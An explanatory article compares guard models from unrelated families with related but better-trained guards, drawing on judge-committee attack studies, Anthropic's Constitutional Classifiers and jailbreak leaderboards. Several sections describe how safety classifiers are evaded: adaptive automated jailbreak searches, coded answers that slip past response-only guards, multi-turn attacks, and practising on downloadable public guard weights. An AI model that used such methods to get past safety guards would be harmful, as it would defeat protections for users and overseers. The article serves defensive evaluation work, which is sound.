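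## Is an unrelated guard safer than a related one with better training?

Better training probably matters more than an unrelated lineage. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared the two directly, but separate studies have tested each. Changing the model family has brought gains that are small or hard to separate from other improvements. By contrast, after Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on the same base model, the guard caught 89% of harmful requests that an unrelated generator had answered, up from 24%.

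### Committees from several families

The best evidence for mixing model families comes from judges, which are language models that score or compare texts. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026), reports that committees of judges from several families resist attacks better than committees from one family. The experiments first appeared in Maloyan and Namiot's *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), so the judge models are now old.

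The researchers attacked five judges: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each judge received 200 prompts, drawn from four tasks, that contained text meant to change its verdict. An attack succeeded if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. The strongest attack used an automated search that adapted to the judge's answers. A committee adopted the majority verdict if at least 60% of its members agreed.

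| Judge or committee | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Committee of three | 39.4% |
| Committee of five | 26.8% |
| Committee of seven | 19.3% |

The fall from 73.8% to 19.3% combines any gain from mixing families with the effects of having more votes and adding judges that were harder to fool than Gemma. The committee of three did only 3.5 points better than Claude alone, which is well within the margin of error. The voting rule may also have helped the largest committee, because a bare majority meets the 60% requirement in a committee of three or five, but a committee of seven needs five votes rather than four.

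Isolating the effect of family would require comparing mixed committees with same-family committees of equal size and strength. Maloyan and Namiot report that mixed committees were significantly more robust (p < 0.01). Maloyan describes the same-family experiments as preliminary and says only that those committees reduced attack success "substantially" less. Strength could also explain some of this difference, since every member of a committee of Gemma models is easily fooled, while a mixed committee can include GPT-4 and Claude.

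Maloyan hypothesizes that judges from different families make less correlated errors, so an attack tailored to one judge fails on enough of the others for the majority to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, majority votes become more accurate as committees grow, but the theorem assumes that members are independent and each right more than half the time. Under the strongest attack, none of the three open models was right more than half the time.

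The transfer rates suggest that the strength of the added judges mattered a lot. Attacks made on open models succeeded 58% of the time on other open models and 35% on the two closed models. Attacks made on closed models succeeded 52% of the time on open models and 32% on the other closed model. Changing the target therefore shifted the success rate by 20 to 23 points, while changing the source shifted it by 3 to 6. These groups combine several families, so the rates don't isolate the effect of lineage, but adding a robust judge should help regardless of its family.

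Even a clear advantage for mixed committees might not carry over to a mixed pair of guard and generator, because committees decide by vote, while an attack on the pair has to get past both models.

Sharing an input source may matter more than sharing a model family. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that joint false rejections by monitors checking payments correlated much more strongly with a shared input source (rank correlation 0.698) than with a shared model family (0.171).

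### How much a change of family is worth

Several studies have measured whether judges from different families make different mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a small advantage for mixing families. The average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from the same model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the gain therefore came from using a different model, even one from the same family. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, but the three most correlated pairs were all models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

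Other results show no dependable advantage from using an unrelated model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found no clear effect of family after controlling for the models' ability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the effect of family varied by dataset. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) paired a Qwen judge with a Gemma auditor and found no reduction in shared errors. The benefit came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one.

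A rough calculation shows what a gain of this size would be worth in a guard. Suppose that 20% of attack prompts breach the generator and the guard misses 20% of all the prompts. When the two rates are equal, the conditional miss rate is:

conditional miss rate = p + phi × (1 − p)

Here p is the shared failure rate. The guard misses about 62% of the prompts that breach the generator with the same-family correlation of 0.52, and about 58% with the cross-family correlation of 0.47.

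Training could match that gain by lowering the guard's overall miss rate from 20% to about 18%, if phi stayed at 0.52. Halving the overall miss rate to 10% would lower the conditional miss rate to about 41%. The correlations come from reasoning and judging tasks, so the values under attack could be quite different. But if they are roughly right, a modest improvement from training would help as much as switching to a guard from a different family.

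### Anthropic's guards are built from Claude

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a related guard can do with extensive training. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used a model without safety training to produce requests and answers that fit the list. They varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and they had a model generate new attacks. They then trained one guard to check prompts and another to check the answer as the generator wrote it.

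*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which combines a guard with a probe of the generator's activations. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the guard, which takes more compute to run. The system then combines their scores.

| Version | Guard built from | Generator | Testing by people | Refusals | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
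| 2025 prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 4,700 hours | about 44% of traffic | not reported |
| Later 2025 version | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | automated tests only | 0.38 points more than without guards | 23.7% more than the generator alone |
| 2026 system | Claude Haiku 4.5, plus a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 1,700 hours | 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of the previous generation's guard cost |

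The 2025 prototype clearly shares a lineage with the model it protected, because Anthropic fine-tuned it from that model. The link is less certain for the guards built from Haiku. Haiku and Sonnet belong to the same family, but Anthropic hasn't disclosed whether they share a pretraining run or whether one learned from the other. The 2026 probe is related to the generator by construction.

For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most requests in a subject. About 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

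Sharma and colleagues later replayed a sample of these people's prompts with different safeguards. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time against the safety-trained generator alone, 2% with the prompt guard added and 0.5% with both guards. If every prompt that beat the guarded system would also have beaten the generator alone, the guards missed only about 4% of the jailbreaks that worked against the generator. An unrelated pair of guards with the same training could therefore have caught at most another 4% of them.

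The prototype's very high refusal rate made this easier, though, because a guard that blocks almost half of all traffic will stop many attacks just by being strict. The later version is better evidence because it cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5% while adding far fewer refusals.

These figures measure the benefit of adding a guard, not of training it better. Two other comparisons come closer to measuring the effect of training. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's subject, the new guards let fewer attacks through on the replayed prompts and refused only about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, down from 44%. This comparison overstates the improvement because nobody had developed attacks specifically against the new guards. But stricter settings can't explain the improvement, because they would have increased refusals.

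The researchers also compared their trained Claude Haiku guards with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they instructed to act as a guard without further training. They tested Sonnet with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 worked examples. The trained guards stopped more attacks, refused fewer legitimate requests and used less compute than Sonnet did in any of these setups. In separate tests, also with Claude guards, detection generally improved with larger guards, more training data and more ways of varying that data.

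### Better guards that stayed in the family

The 2025 response-side guard wasn't given the prompt, so an attacker could ask the generator to answer in coded language that looked harmless by itself. A change of lineage might not have fixed this weakness. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both 2025 guards with one that reads the answer together with the conversation. Like the old prompt guard, it was a fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku.

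A vulnerability counted as high-risk if an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new guard, so the rate per query fell by about half. Four of the older system's vulnerabilities yielded answers to all eight questions. The 2026 system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and it didn't yield answers to all eight.

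These counts are too small for a precise comparison. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between tests. The reduction in cost is much clearer than the gain in robustness.

The successor's design also provides some evidence about diversity. Cunningham and colleagues tested combinations of safeguards on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks on Anthropic's systems. Scores from the probe and the Haiku guard were less correlated than scores from two separate guard models, and combining the probe with the Haiku guard stopped more attacks than combining the two guards. The probe therefore added new information even though it was closely related to the generator. But both guard models came from Anthropic and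 read the same text, so an unrelated guard might have differed from the Haiku guard as much as the probe did.

This probe did far better than the one Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna, which blocked only 30 of 800 attack prompts. Anthropic's probe used every layer of the generator and was trained on a large dataset that included jailbreaks, while theirs used one layer. The Vicuna prompts also came from searches that could adapt to the safeguards, whereas Anthropic's test reused old attacks that had not been developed against its probe.

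Expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of the Claude guards, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The guards also cover only a few especially dangerous subjects, so their results don't show how well a general-purpose guard would handle fraud or self-harm.

### Why comparisons of whole systems can't settle it

Systems from different developers differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard of four systems, each made up of a generator and any safeguards its developer had added. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each system. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biological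 weapons or hacking.

| System | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |

FAR.AI attributes the strong results to several independent layers of protection, but it didn't test the layers separately or replace one guard with another, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much each layer contributed. The generators also differ in their safety training, and the developers may use different numbers of guards and different thresholds. Most of the guards' base models are secret. The ones Anthropic has disclosed come from the Claude family, so the result for Claude Fable 5 is not evidence for unrelated guards.

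Attack success can also differ widely without any change of lineage. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models. Attacks that spanned several messages succeeded 88% of the time on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut the rate by more than 40 percentage points.

In the same tests, the ranking of models changed considerably with the type of attack. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate rose from about 18% for single messages to 73% for longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest of all the models in conversations, about 8%.

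More recent results produced yet another ranking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes tests of prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. NVIDIA's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Google had a weak result in FAR.AI's test and the best one in Gray Swan's, but the tests used different Gemini generations and attacks. Neither test provides information about the lineage of Google's guards.

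### When the attacker targets both models

Low transfer protects less against an attacker who can test prompts on the complete system. Transfer rates measure how often prompts developed against the generator alone also get past the guard. An attacker who optimises against both models keeps only the prompts that get past both and builds on them, and the transfer rate doesn't measure how hard it is to find such prompts this way.

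Suppose that 2% of the prompts that breach the generator also get past the guard. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance, an attacker who tried 50 of them would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who tried 100 would have an 87% chance. With a transfer rate of 10%, the attacker would need about 10 tries on average instead of 50. A lower transfer rate means the attacker needs more tries, which gives the operator more time to notice and ban the account, but the attack can still succeed.

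Real attempts aren't independent. A guard that recognises the subject of a request may block every version that states it plainly, so the attacker could fail far more often than this calculation suggests. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve much faster than one who tries prompts at random. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks of safeguards, more attacks often got through than expected from testing the safeguards separately.

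They also cite earlier research on combined classifiers, which found that an attacker who exploits a property shared by all the members can defeat the whole group with no more effort than it takes to defeat one. Models of different lineages share properties of this kind, including shortcuts such as treating blunt wording as a sign of harm.

Anthropic's testers attacked the guard and the generator together, and Sharma and colleagues had told them how the system was arranged. Their results are therefore relevant to this harder case and show that a related guard can resist attacks well. But the testers didn't have the guards' weights. Anyone can download a public guard such as Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard and practise attacks on a private copy. Direct attacks have defeated public guards of every lineage tested so far.

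A deployer who fine-tunes a public guard and keeps the new weights private denies attackers an exact copy. But attacks made on the public version could still transfer, since transfer is most reliable between very closely related models. To prevent this, the extra training would need to change what the guard detects as well as its weights.

### What to ask about a candidate guard

A deployer can usually learn more by testing guards than by comparing their lineages. The most useful figure is the conditional miss rate, which is how often a guard misses the prompts that breach the deployer's own generator. A vendor can't supply this figure for every customer because different prompts breach different generators. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength depends on the combination of safeguards, attacker and generator, so a score from someone else's system is only a rough guide.

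The test should include jailbreaks that adapt over several messages. It should also use the deployer's actual settings, because a single option changed Grok's results substantially.

A test would need about 2,400 successful jailbreaks per guard to distinguish a conditional miss rate of 62% from one of 58%, the gap in the earlier calculation. It would need only about 90 to distinguish 62% from 41%. These figures assume a separate set of jailbreaks for each guard, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both guards on the same prompts reduces the number needed, but a deployer with a few hundred jailbreaks will still have trouble detecting a benefit from lineage as small as the one found among judges.

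The deployer should also check how often each guard blocks legitimate requests, and compare candidates at the same false-alarm rate. On a service with a million legitimate requests a day, a 0.05% rate would wrongly block 500 a day, and a 0.38% rate would block 3,800. An average can hide higher rates in particular subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that their guards' extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a company serving chemists would need to test those questions separately.

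An unrelated guard can make a system refuse more safe prompts, because its false alarms may overlap less with the system's other refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately on a set of safe but difficult prompts, and at least one safeguard led to a refusal for 60% of the prompts. If the mistaken refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81%.

Finally, a deployer should ask for results on attacks that the guard's makers didn't use in training. Young's test suggests that familiar attacks can make a guard look much better than it is. Sharma and colleagues included 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from their guards' training data. Cunningham and colleagues tested only on exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. A vendor can report similar results, and a deployer can commission new attacks after the guard's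 release, so that its makers could not have trained on them.
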